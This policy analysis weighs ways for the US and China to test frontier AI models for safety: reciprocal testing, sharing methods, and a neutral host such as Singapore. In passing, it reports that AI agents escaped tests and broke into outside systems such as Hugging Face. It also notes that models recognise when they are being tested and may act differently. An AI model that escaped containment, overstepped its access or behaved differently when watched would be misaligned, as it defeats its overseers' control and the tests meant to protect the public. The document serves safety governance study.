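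Concordia AI continuously compares models from both countries through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which follows 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and covers hacking, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. Concordia launched a second version in Shanghai on 19 July 2026, when multiple models had crossed a key threshold, according to its newsletter, AI Safety in China. Repeated tests are good for spotting trends, but tests of the closed American models presumably depend on ordinary queries, so a falling risk score could mean a less capable model or just a better filter.

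CAICT, the state research institute, tested only Chinese models in its best-known round of safety tests. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) describes the round, which took place in July 2025 and covered 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai (then called Zhipu). CAICT rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. It mostly publishes its results without naming the models, so an American laboratory could download many of these models but would not know which two CAICT rated as high risk.

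### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

The closest precedent for reciprocal testing between rivals comes from two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. In the summer of 2025 each ran safety tests on the other's publicly available models and published the results on its own blog. OpenAI called it the "first major cross-lab exercise in safety and alignment testing", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up For Research On Hallucinations, Jailbreaking*. *OpenAI and Anthropic Share Models for Joint AI Safety Testing* reports that the companies gave each other limited access through their ordinary APIs. They did not share weights, but they relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models so that filters would not interrupt the tests.

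ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* (2025) reports that both companies' reasoning models, including Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, resisted jailbreaks, while OpenAI's conversational model GPT-4.1 was easier to jailbreak. The testers also found sharp differences in how often the models made things up or declined to answer, and cases of sycophancy, where a model encouraged harmful behavior. OpenAI was mainly interested in what the models tended to do, which is less sensitive than how much they could help someone build a weapon. This made the exercise easier to agree on and publish, so it is weak evidence that rivals would share the tests governments care about most.

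In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic nearly agreed to test each other's models again on firmer terms, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of that story, reports that the agreement would have been legally binding, that each company would have tested models the other already sold but not unreleased ones, and that both promised not to keep the other's data. That promise could protect the tester as well as the developer, since the company running a model can read the questions testers send it.

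The talks between OpenAI and Anthropic got as far as contracts and then collapsed. The two companies had completed a voluntary exercise a year earlier, so Ehsan (2026) goes too far in arguing, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, that the failure exposes a trap no voluntary safety agreement can escape. They also haven't given up on cooperation. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working on safety measures with Anthropic and Google DeepMind (*OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, Claims Journal, 2026). Rivals may find it easier to run one exercise than to sign a contract that commits them to more.

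The failed terms would have given OpenAI and Anthropic little new access, because they covered only models already on sale. The two companies did not sign, even though the terms were balanced between them. The same terms would be lopsided between American and Chinese laboratories.

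## The case for testing together and the designs proposed

American and Chinese laboratories already test many of the same models separately, so supporters of joint testing need to show what the two sides would gain from testing together. Their arguments for joint testing are stronger than their plans for carrying it out. Several of the published designs take up only a sentence or two of a longer article, and none specifies both which models the testers would examine and how much access they would get.

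### What the two sides would gain

The case for testing together begins with harms that cross borders. Daniel Castro, a vice-president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, makes this argument in *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI* (2025). A country can deal alone with a faulty self-driving car, which hurts people in one city, but a model that helps someone design a biological weapon "endangers everyone across the globe", whichever country built it. Castro also sees a commercial motive, because after a serious failure other countries might each demand their own tests, which would slow both American and Chinese companies.

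Accidents are a shared danger too. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), describes one in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). An OpenAI agent reportedly escaped from a test into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and responders contained it with help from an open Chinese model made by Z.ai. Xiao sees the episode as a sign that countries need each other when AI fails unexpectedly. It illustrates the shared danger well, but it is a poor example of cooperation because anyone can download an open model without asking its developer for help.

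Xiao also worries that a government will mistake an accident for an attack, a danger she had raised before the May summit in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026). If an American AI agent strayed into a Chinese power company's network, Chinese officials might have only hours to decide whether someone had sent it. If Chinese experts had tested similar agents alongside American ones, they would at least know how such agents tend to go wrong. To prevent this kind of mistake, Xiao relies mainly on emergency contacts, which would be faster than testing.

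Joint testing might also make each side less afraid of what the other is hiding. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) argue that if Beijing came to see American AI as a threat to Communist Party rule, it might respond with anything from cutting corners on safety to declaring war. They want the United States to reassure China, along with commitments that each side can verify, probably by tracking computing power. They don't propose that the two countries test each other's models.

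Tests can reassure governments only about the models that the testers see. An article in Lawfare points out that a country could share an inferior model and develop a better one in secret. Joint testing is more promising for checking specific suspicions. Xiao mentions that China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that Alibaba then banned its staff from using the product. Engineers from both countries could try to reproduce the reported flaw in the same version and publish what they found, whereas at present each government can believe its own experts.

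Avoiding duplicated work is a weaker argument for joint testing than it looks. Both countries are certainly building similar tests. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* notes that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework requires developers to test for extreme dangers before release, and that other governments and companies are moving the same way. Castro hopes that joint work would "reduce redundancy" and "improve coverage". But these aims conflict, because skipping a test that another team has run saves money but gives up a chance to catch that team's mistakes. The 12-point gap between the American and Chinese scores for DeepSeek's R1-0528 was found only because two laboratories had asked the model the same questions. It would make sense to share the cost of building practice networks and writing tasks, then have both teams run them.

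I think the best argument is that a second team will notice different things.

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) reports that American adversarial testing concentrated on powerful general models with both military and civilian uses, while Chinese requirements covered AI systems of all kinds. Testers who work so differently are less likely to share blind spots. This matters more now that many models show evaluation awareness, which means they recognise that they are probably being tested and may behave differently. A model that recognises one laboratory's style of test might not recognise another's. According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told a Brookings event in October that technical exchanges on evaluation awareness and loss of control could improve safety. He was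 talking about exchanges between experts, though, which can take place without a shared model.

### The published designs

Castro would start with shared records of AI incidents and vulnerabilities, then add joint red-team exercises on advanced models. Researchers would work under "academic or multilateral frameworks with strict intellectual property protections". They could later study how to stop people from removing a model's safeguards, how to identify leaked models and how to check the security of the computers that run AI models. Castro does not name any models or say what access the researchers would have, where they would work or who would read their findings.

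He also writes that "none of this work requires trust or political alignment". This may be true of comparing incident records or sending ordinary queries to a model, but it is hard to believe that a developer would turn off its safeguards for a team from the rival country without either. An academic framework would keep intelligence agencies at a distance, but university researchers have only the access that a company chooses to give them.

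Cai Cuihong, deputy director of an AI governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, makes reciprocity the main condition. According to aisafetychina's summary of her May article, the two countries would exchange model-evaluation methods, red teaming and incident reports. They would keep to high-risk subjects such as cyberattacks, AI-enabled fraud and loss of control over autonomous systems, and would not exclude developing countries from AI governance.

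"Exchange" could mean that the two sides tell each other how they do red teaming, or that each lets the other attack its models. Only the second would be reciprocal testing as defined earlier, and it isn't clear from Cai's summary which is meant. She is much clearer that China would refuse to be "folded passively" into assessment frameworks that the United States defines alone. On these terms, CAISI could not invite Chinese developers to test their models on its own private benchmark. Her openness to other countries could also cause trouble, since companies will be less willing to show a model's weaknesses as more governments read the results.

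The proposals from CISS fall short of joint testing, since neither country would test the other's models. In May, Xiao suggested technical exchanges on evaluation and "joint or parallel scenario exercises", in which officials and experts would presumably rehearse a crisis. Her September article adds a joint technical working group that would meet regularly and could do so online or in a third country. It would try to bring the two countries' evaluation methods and expectations for testing before release closer together. Once the group had agreed on methods, it would be a natural place to plan tests of each other's models.

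Xiao addresses two practical matters that the other designs mostly ignore. Researchers need to know that taking part won't make it harder for them to travel or work with foreign colleagues later, and the governments should avoid imposing new sanctions just before a session. Even a detailed testing plan would be useless if the Chinese experts could not get visas.

The World Internet Conference report of November 2026 has the most detailed plan. It recommends starting with exchanges of methods and joint evaluations, then gradually exploring mutual recognition, in which each side accepts the other's findings instead of repeating the tests. The early work would produce common rules for classifying risks, setting test conditions and presenting results. The participants would also build benchmarks together and carry out "joint red teaming under controlled conditions". Cooperation could begin with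 AI agents, cyber misuse and fraud, critical systems and biosecurity, but the report leaves out military uses.

It also asks testers to separate what a model can do from the risk that remains once its safeguards are on. They would record who did the assessment, what they tested, what they found, how the developer responded and when to reassess. After a fix, they would repeat the test. Companies would provide the conditions for evaluation while protecting confidential information, though the report doesn't explain how they could do both when the tester comes from a rival country.

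The report also does not assign any of this work to the United States and China in particular. Its plan is for all countries. Of the 24 it assessed, fewer than 40% had relatively stable arrangements for red teaming and safety audits, and fewer than 30% had them for sharing risk information across borders and holding joint exercises. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax contributed to the report, but none of the leading American AI developers did. American officials could easily see it as a Chinese plan with foreign advisers, even though one of the report's three leaders works at the University of Cambridge.

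The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between prominent Chinese and Western scientists, produced a different design, in which foreign testers would not need access to a model. Participants have included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and the group had met five times by 2026, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026). Under its 2024 statement from Venice, which appears in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, developers would show their own country's authorities that their systems will not cross agreed red lines, and an international body would coordinate. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) reports that the scientists also called for research on ways to check safety claims made by developers and potentially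 by other states.

Lawfare's proposal goes much further than any of these. It would merge two of the most successful American and Chinese laboratories into one, which would have to be the best in the world. Both countries would use its models, so neither would need to wonder about the other's. This solves the hidden-model problem only while the joint laboratory stays ahead, and each government would have a strong reason to keep a good team at home in case it fell behind. Such a merger is very hard to imagine, given that OpenAI and Anthropic could not finish a contract to test models already on sale.

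In July, 1,386 employees of AI companies also asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The statement they signed, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), does not propose cross-testing.

| Design | Who tests | Models and risks | Access and place | Who sees results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castro | Researchers from both countries | Advanced models; weapons and cyberattacks | Academic or multilateral framework; access not stated | Not stated |
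| Cai | Not stated | Models not stated; cyberattacks, fraud, loss of control | Reciprocal terms; details not stated | Not stated |
| Xiao | Working group compares methods; no joint model tests | Frontier models; misuse and malfunctions | No model access proposed; online or in a third country | Not stated |
| World Internet Conference | Specialist bodies, with companies' help | Frontier models and agents; cyber, fraud, critical systems, biosecurity | "Controlled conditions"; access and place not stated | Companies and regulators, with some public explanation; foreign access not settled |
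| Venice statement | Developers, answering to their own authorities | Advanced systems; agreed red lines | Within each country | Domestic authorities; foreign access not settled |
| Lawfare | Joint laboratory | The laboratory's own models | Shared laboratory; place not stated | Both countries use the models; test reports not stated |

The gaps in the table are mostly in the columns that would cause the most argument. A plan for "joint red teaming" with no stated access level could mean a few students trying jailbreaks on a public chatbot or a government team retraining a copy of the weights. The World Internet Conference report is also the only one of the six to say much about what follows a bad result. It suggests limiting how the developer deploys the model, but no foreign tester could enforce that.

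Many of these experts, including Castro, put incident reporting before testing. At the Brookings event, Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested beginning with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, some of it already public. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, put an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns first among its five goals for the dialogue. The two governments agreed to an incident channel in September. Castro's next step would be a joint red-team exercise, but the governments will learn little about working together from the channel until they decide what to report through it.

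### An illustration: one model from each side

None of the proposed designs covers an exercise from start to finish. The exercise described here is an illustration, and its terms and numbers are invented.

CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory agree to measure the hacking ability of two unreleased models. Model A is American, and its developer will keep the weights private. Model B is Chinese, and its developer plans to publish the weights in two months. Both developers consent and provide the second level of access, a version of each model that doesn't refuse requests. Each model stays on its developer's servers.

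The two teams write down the rules before anyone runs a test. Each team runs each of 40 tasks ten times on each model, for 1,600 attempts in all. A model counts as solving a task if it succeeds at least three times out of ten. If it solves 20 or more tasks, its developer adds safeguards or retrains it, and the teams test it again. Agreeing on that threshold beforehand stops either side from raising it after its own country's model reaches it.

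Each team writes 20 of the tasks, using practice networks with software flaws the makers have already disclosed and patched. This keeps the secret American benchmark out of the exercise, and neither side has to reveal a flaw it might want to use. However, known flaws make the test less informative. A model may have read about them during training, so a high score doesn't show that it could discover a new one.

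The teams then practise on GLM-5.2, an older open-weight model that both can download. Suppose CAISI's score is 10 points higher. They compare settings and find that the Shanghai team stopped each attempt after one hour, while CAISI allowed three, so they agree on three. Without this step, they would probably have argued about the same discrepancy later, when testing a model that one of the countries was proud of.

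Now they test models A and B, each team using its own prompts and hacking tools.

| Tasks solved, out of 40 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|
| By the American team | 24 | 14 |
| By the Chinese team | 21 | 19 |
| By both teams | 20 | 12 |
| By at least one team | 25 | 21 |
| Confirmed after repeat runs | 24 | 20 |

The teams disagree on five tasks for model A and nine for model B. For each, the team that succeeded shares its prompts and tools with the other team, which uses them to make ten new attempts. The task counts only if the model again succeeds at least three times. This retest guards against luck, since two teams making 20 attempts between them will find more successes than one team making ten, even if the second team adds no skill. Four of the five disputed tasks pass the retest for model A, and eight of the nine pass for model B.

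Model A passes the threshold whichever team tests it, but Model B reaches it only in the joint result. Working alone, the American team, which had less experience with the Chinese model, would have reported 14 tasks, and the Chinese team would have reported 19, just under the threshold. Adding a second team was therefore worthwhile, but the teams had to reveal some of their best elicitation methods to settle the nine disputed tasks.

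Next the teams repeat the tasks with the developers' normal safeguards on. Model A now solves two and model B solves nine. These results are reasonable estimates of what a customer could do with the same prompts, though model B's holds only until its developer releases the weights.

Each developer gets the complete record for its own model. The two governments get the scores, the test settings and a list of the disputed tasks, but no working attacks. The public gets a short report with both models' scores, a warning that the tests involved known flaws in undefended networks, and a date for the next review.

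Both developers then have to act, since both models reached 20. Model A's developer tightens its filters, and in a retest with safeguards on, the model solves no tasks, down from two. Model B's developer can't rely on filters, so it removes hacking material from the training data and retrains the model. The new version solves 13 tasks when retested without safeguards. If the developer published the original weights anyway, CAISI would have no power to stop it. Beijing probably would have that power, but the testing agreement would have to say whether Beijing had promised to use it.

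## The case for exchanging methods and testing separately

Some American experts would prefer each country to test its own models and tell the other how it does so, without giving the other's testers access. An American team might explain how it checks whether a model can help design a pathogen, and a Chinese team might explain how it tests models before registering them, but neither would share a model or a score. The exchange of "best practices" that Bessent said he expected in November would fit this approach.

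### AI safety in parallel

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) calls the approach "AI safety in parallel". He thinks strong, binding agreements are probably out of reach for now. Each government would instead reduce the risks from its own models for its own security, whatever the other does. The two would stay in contact to get better at building safe systems and to have some idea of each other's precautions. He expects that without this contact, leaders in each country would assume the other side had given up on safety in order to win.

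Sheehan considers methods of testing for dangerous new abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or deliberately evading a human operator's control, among the most valuable things to share. If officials decide that technical detail is too risky, they can describe their general approach instead. Sheehan thinks American officials could also learn from the system of compulsory registration and testing for models that China has spent four years building. He doesn't want the United States to copy that system, much of which conflicts with American ideas of free speech.

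Sheehan would not let either side trade safety work for something else. If China offered to do more testing in return for better American chips, he would refuse, because making AI safe takes sustained effort and a government that treats it as a concession will do it half-heartedly. Refusing also makes sense because the next American chip restriction would give Beijing an excuse to stop testing.

To decide what to share, Sheehan compares how much a technique improves a model's safety with how much it improves its capabilities. If it would make a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, he would probably want even an adversary to have it. These gains might mean that attempts at misuse succeed 15 times in 100 instead of 20, and that the model solves 51 tasks instead of 50. Nobody can measure either gain that precisely, and a 2% gain in hacking ability would worry Washington more than a 2% gain in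 translation.

The rule also suits safeguards better than tests. A test improves safety only once someone acts on the result, whereas a better way of prompting a model can improve its performance immediately. Some parts of a testing method easily satisfy the rule, such as how many times to repeat a task or how long to let the model work, but prompts that improve the model's performance might not.

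### What to share and what to keep back

In their July Brookings article, MacCarthy and Schonander adopt Sheehan's idea and propose an agenda for the talks. The talks would start with a short list of dangers, including cyberattacks, biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and errors such as defective code that could badly damage critical infrastructure. For each danger, the two sides would explain how they test a model before release and how they reduce the risk. They would meet regularly, and might also agree to contact each other between meetings if something urgent happened.

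MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, would keep Chinese access to American models off the agenda. Anthropic announced in April that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown flaws in software, and it gave selected organisations access so that they could strengthen their defences. The group has since grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive turned down a request from a Chinese think tank. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that access might help Chinese institutions defend their networks, but consider the subject too politically damaging in Washington to raise. They would also stop American officials from using the talks to press China to close its open models. Engineers could discuss how to make an open-weight model more secure, but their governments would not negotiate over whether to publish it.

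Some supporters of talks want them to go further. Brookings cites Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants agreements that would place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander think this treats the dialogue too much like arms control. They prefer the example of the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, in which neither Biden nor Xi made his commitment to human control conditional on the other's. The two governments had to negotiate only the timing and setting of the announcement.

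In *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, Knight and Singer propose that the two countries discuss how to look for a danger but not what they find. One of their examples is a "wet-lab proxy study", in which testers measure whether a model's help lets people with different levels of expertise, working in a secure laboratory, make dangerous compounds faster or more accurately than they could from published literature. The two countries could share the laboratory's security rules and the harmless experiments that stand in for dangerous ones. They would keep secret the methods that experts use to get help from the model and the chemical or biological knowledge that would make its answers dangerous.

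Knight and Singer treat safeguards similarly. Engineers could compare content filters and limits on what an AI agent may do, but not anything that requires looking inside the model. They would also discuss how to run red teams, for example by using other language models in place of some human experts, without revealing the tricks that work.

Sharing a protocol but testing separately protects each side's secrets. However, each side would keep its elicitation methods to itself, so two laboratories could follow the same protocol and still disagree about how dangerous a model is.

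The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) goes further, proposing a regular working group in which officials, scientists, companies and safety organisations from both countries would explain how they use testing and restrictions to slow the most dangerous AI development. It also suggests that American officials brief their Chinese counterparts on the Hugging Face break-in and take questions, which would be more concrete than a talk about principles. The group would also explore a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm, though Washington would want to coordinate with its allies before seriously considering any joint scheme. The Center for American Progress therefore sees exchanging methods as a possible step towards joint testing, while Sheehan presents it as worthwhile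 even if nothing follows.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is more cautious. It suggests that avoiding technical cooperation altogether may be safer, because a test of hacking ability, for instance, could help train a model to hack. RAND suggests that the two countries instead discuss risk-management rules, danger thresholds and incident reporting. It thinks the United States could learn from China about reporting, since all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of it.

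### How risky is each kind of cooperation?

An April 2025 study by Bucknall and colleagues is the most careful attempt to sort safe subjects from risky ones. Singer is one of its 22 authors, so it is not fully independent support for his proposal. The study considers four risks of any technical cooperation between rivals. Cooperation could make AI more capable everywhere, including in harmful ways, or help the rival catch up. It could also expose secrets about something other than AI, such as the weak points of a country's digital infrastructure, or give someone a chance to do damage, perhaps by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

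Bucknall and colleagues put these questions to four areas of work and rated each risk.

| Area | Makes AI more capable everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification research | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
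| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident. They are the best suited to exchange because they mostly record what both sides already know, and writing them requires no access to a model. The main danger is that governments and companies will use them to favour themselves, as they sometimes do with international standards.

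Verification research develops ways to check claims, such as how much computing power went into training a model. The two sides can agree beforehand on what a check may reveal. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. A checking device might still expose details of the hardware, and a rival that helped design it might hide a backdoor to fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues propose developing such tools in public and paying people to find the flaws.

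Infrastructure, the computers and software that researchers use for safety work, is harder to share because it has so many other uses. Someone could use a computing cluster built for safety experiments to develop a harmful system, and connecting the cluster to existing national systems might reveal how those systems work. Some software is much less sensitive. The study names Inspect, the British testing software, as an example that probably does not expose secrets.

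Evaluations are harder to share than protocols because a serious test of hacking or weapons skills could reveal the expert knowledge and elicitation methods behind it. A developer who wants a model to have a dangerous skill could also use the test's scores to check whether the latest version is getting closer. Joint testing carries a greater risk of harm than sharing a set of questions because of the access it gives the rival, though Bucknall and colleagues think the rival would be unlikely to do damage completely undetected.

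The ratings rest on the researchers' judgement rather than on measurements, and no risk in the table is rated above moderate. The study also leaves the benefits of each kind of cooperation for later research. This omission matters a great deal for protocols, which are safe to share partly because they contain little that is new, and so may do less good. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites the study when it lists certain "risk evaluations" among the promising areas for cooperation, which sounds more encouraging than the study's own ratings.

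An exchange of testing methods falls between protocols and evaluations. An agreement to run every task ten times and report the time limit is a protocol, while advice on getting a model to reveal what it knows about viruses belongs with evaluations. Knight and Singer's rule of sharing how to run a test but not its content is meant to keep exchanges closer to protocols, which are safer to share.

That will be difficult on the subjects that experts most want to discuss. For *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel asked 13 people to rate 12 topics for their value and for the chance that official talks would make progress on them. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in dialogues with China, and six worked on AI safety or in unofficial dialogues. Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats ranked among the best topics overall, but tests for these threats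 contain much of the knowledge that Bucknall and colleagues worry about sharing. The former officials were more pessimistic than the other group, and gave only nuclear risk and the use of new models to fix open-source software a better than even chance of progress. The participants came from Kimmel's own contacts and their referrals, so the poll is only a rough guide.

### What an exchange would leave unknown

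If Chinese officials explained in convincing detail how their laboratories check whether a model can copy itself to another computer, the Americans would learn that Chinese laboratories know how to run the test, but not whether anyone had run it on the model that a company planned to release next month, or what the result was.

Sheehan accepts that American officials can't take such statements on trust, but he argues that a long technical conversation often shows whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk, which helps in predicting what it will do. This is partly persuasive, because it is hard to bluff through several hours of questions from specialists. But a developer can understand a danger without having it under control. The models that broke into outside systems in July were internal ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which both have a great deal of testing expertise, and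 Beijing would not have learned what those models could do from a good briefing on American methods.

Outsiders also cannot see whether a laboratory uses what it has learned. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that in late 2025 Chinese laboratories acknowledged the practice of testing for dangerous capabilities but had not systematically adopted it. Some may have done so since, as Moonshot's and Alibaba's claims to have removed hacking data suggest. The 2015 agreement between the United States and China not to steal trade secrets through hacking for commercial advantage is a discouraging precedent. Kimmel describes it as short-lived and unenforceable, since neither side trusted the other to judge intent.

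American testers can partly get around this by downloading Chinese open-weight models. If CAISI explained a common jailbreak to Chinese developers and it still worked on their next models, CAISI would know that its advice had failed. It still could not tell whether a developer had skipped testing for the jailbreak or had tested for it and released the model anyway. Chinese testers can't check even this much on closed American models.

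Independent domestic audits might help without giving a rival access. An Illinois law will require them for frontier models from January 2028, according to the Center for American Progress. If the auditors published enough, Chinese experts could at least see that someone other than the developer had done the tests. In a commentary, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV has already demanded third-party audits of American companies as part of any talks about rules.

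### Is better testing at home enough?

Supporters can reply that most of the benefit does not depend on checking. If Moonshot learns a better test from CAISI and finds a dangerous ability before it publishes a model's weights, Americans are safer even if the US government never learns of it. The Center for American Progress makes this argument about research on keeping AI under control. It wants both countries to publish this work, but thinks the United States might gain from publishing some of it even if China did not, partly because Chinese developers could build the findings into open models used worldwide.

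RAND raises the possibility that safer technology can encourage people to take more risks with it. American officials decided against sharing nuclear locks with Pakistan partly because they feared that better control over its weapons would lead it to keep them at higher readiness. Similarly, a Chinese military that found its AI systems more reliable might deploy them sooner, while they were still unreliable enough to start a crisis. This is a stronger objection to sharing ways of making models reliable than to sharing tests, since a good test can also show that a system isn't ready.

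Exchanging methods is harder to rely on when safety requires a large sacrifice. Sheehan's approach depends on each country doing what is needed for its own sake. That is reasonable for a test that takes a few days, and the nuclear statement that Brookings admires required little of either side. It is less reasonable if the test shows that a company should hold back its best model for six months. On 8 September Bessent rejected a pause in AI development, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", the Center for American Progress reports. A government that thinks this way will want to know what its rival's models can do and whether the rival is holding any back, and it can't learn either of these things from a description of the rival's testing methods.

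## The case for tests in Singapore or another neutral country

A neutral host could tell each government something about the other's models without giving that government's testers access to them. Singapore is a natural candidate because it has a testing institute and regular contact with AI companies from both countries, but it would do some of a host's jobs much better than others.

### What a host could do

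The simplest thing a neutral country can do is provide a room for the American and Chinese teams to test in. Both teams have to trust the host not to listen in and not to turn anyone away at the border. Xiao's proposed working group could meet in a third country on these terms, though some of the Chinese experts may find it hard to get there. An executive at the data company Bright Data said that researchers at some of its Chinese customers can't leave China without telling the government (Ang, 2026, *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore*).

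A host could also run the tests with its own staff, following a plan that both sides agree on. No Chinese tester would have access to an American model, which removes the most obvious objection to reciprocal testing. But both sides would depend on the host's skill as well as its discretion. Even a neutral host that is bad at elicitation will make both countries' models look safer than they are, which is dangerous.

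Z.ai cannot check the low score that CAISI gave GLM-5.2 on a private software test, and it has no particular reason to trust the Americans who wrote the questions. If a neutral host kept a secret set of questions instead, developers could not train their models on them, and neither government could pick questions that favored its own companies.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each country writes 100 tasks and gives them to the host, which shows neither country the other's. After each round of testing, the host draws 20 of the 200 tasks at random, shows them to both sides and replaces them with new ones. If a fifth of the whole set were faulty or slanted, the chance that all 20 were sound would be only about 1%. Both sides could therefore check the quality of the tests while most of the tasks stayed secret. They would still have to trust the host to draw the tasks fairly and guard the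 rest.

Testing in a neutral country works better for Chinese models than for American ones. The host can download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines, so the developer never sees the test questions. With a closed model, the questions go to the developer's servers, so OpenAI or Anthropic would have to promise not to keep them, or else give the host the weights.

The most demanding job for the host is certifying models, which means deciding whether they are safe enough to release or sell. Both governments would have to accept the host's danger thresholds, and keep accepting them when a model from one of their own leading companies failed.

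### Singapore's institutions and contacts

Singapore's AI Safety Institute is a partnership between the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, and the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. The institute's *About Us* page describes two main kinds of testing. One checks whether models work reliably and safely in different languages and cultures, and the other studies AI agents, for instance whether they leak data during routine tasks. None of the projects on the page measures models' hacking skill or their ability to help with biological weapons.

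The institute has a lot of experience testing with other governments. It has worked with the Japanese, Canadian and South Korean institutes, and Singapore helped lead a multinational exercise in ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese, according to MDDI's *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit*. But Beijing would notice that Japan, Canada and South Korea are all American allies. The institute's page does not name the models it has tested, so it is unclear whether they included both American and Chinese models.

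Singapore also has its own testing software, Project Moonshot, which is unrelated to the Chinese company Moonshot AI. IMDA's *Redefining AI safety* (2026) describes it as an open-source toolkit, and the institute has used it to test agents in several languages. American and Chinese engineers could therefore inspect the code before a test instead of taking it on trust. The advantage is modest because CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory already use Inspect, the free British software.

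Singapore has done more to bring the two countries' experts together. In April 2025 it held a scientific meeting on AI safety that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta attended, along with people from 11 countries, including the United States and China (Euronews, 2025). The meeting led to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which was assembled from existing research agendas and revised over several rounds of comments from the participants.

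A second meeting in May 2026 produced an updated version with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and from Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which would probably do much of the testing for China, also contributed. So did the British, Japanese and South Korean government institutes, but the list does not include CAISI.

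Agreeing on research priorities is much easier than agreeing on a testing plan. The 2026 document argues that countries often share an interest in research on managing AI's risks, "at least outside areas of sensitive intellectual property", but unreleased frontier models are among the most sensitive intellectual property. However, its priorities include secure access for independent testers, so experts from both countries' companies have at least put their names to the idea.

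A better precedent for a host is a red-teaming challenge that Singapore organised to test how well advanced models handle the region's languages and values. According to *Strengthening global AI safety*, Chinese experts took part, alongside others from Southeast Asia, India, Japan and South Korea. The Chinese experts worked under a Singaporean organiser's rules, roughly as they would under a neutral host, though the subject was much less sensitive.

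American companies have recently started to discuss testing with Singapore directly. In June 2026 Singapore and Microsoft signed an agreement on testing frontier models (Lee, 2026, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*). According to TechNode Global, they will write a paper on how governments and infrastructure operators could get access to such models for safety tests. In October Anthropic promised technical exchanges with the Singapore government to evaluate its models (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*). Singapore's links with Chinese companies are looser. Alibaba and Tencent use Singapore as a base for expanding abroad, and Alibaba's staff contribute to the Consensus, but neither link gives Singapore's testers access to an unreleased Chinese model.

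### How much Singapore could take on

Singapore's ministers are keen to host discussions. In Teo (2026), *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, the digital minister called hosting the May meeting an honour and a privilege. She also said Singapore could contribute to governance, cybersecurity and "real-world testing in complex urban environments", but she did not offer to test American and Chinese frontier models for the two governments.

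In October, Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong called for an independent global watchdog that could audit AI systems and gradually tighten its requirements (Zaidi (2026), *PM Wong calls for an independent global body to oversee AI policies*). Later that month he suggested an international pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents, so that countries and companies could learn from each other's failures (AsiaOne (2026), *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*).

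These ideas may make it harder for Singapore to act as a host. Singapore is neutral between the United States and China, but in September it joined more than 20 countries and the European Union in calling for binding international government oversight of frontier models, as Garekar (2026) reports in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*. The White House has warned against this kind of "global governance", so American officials might accept Singapore as a host more readily if it were not also proposing an international oversight body.

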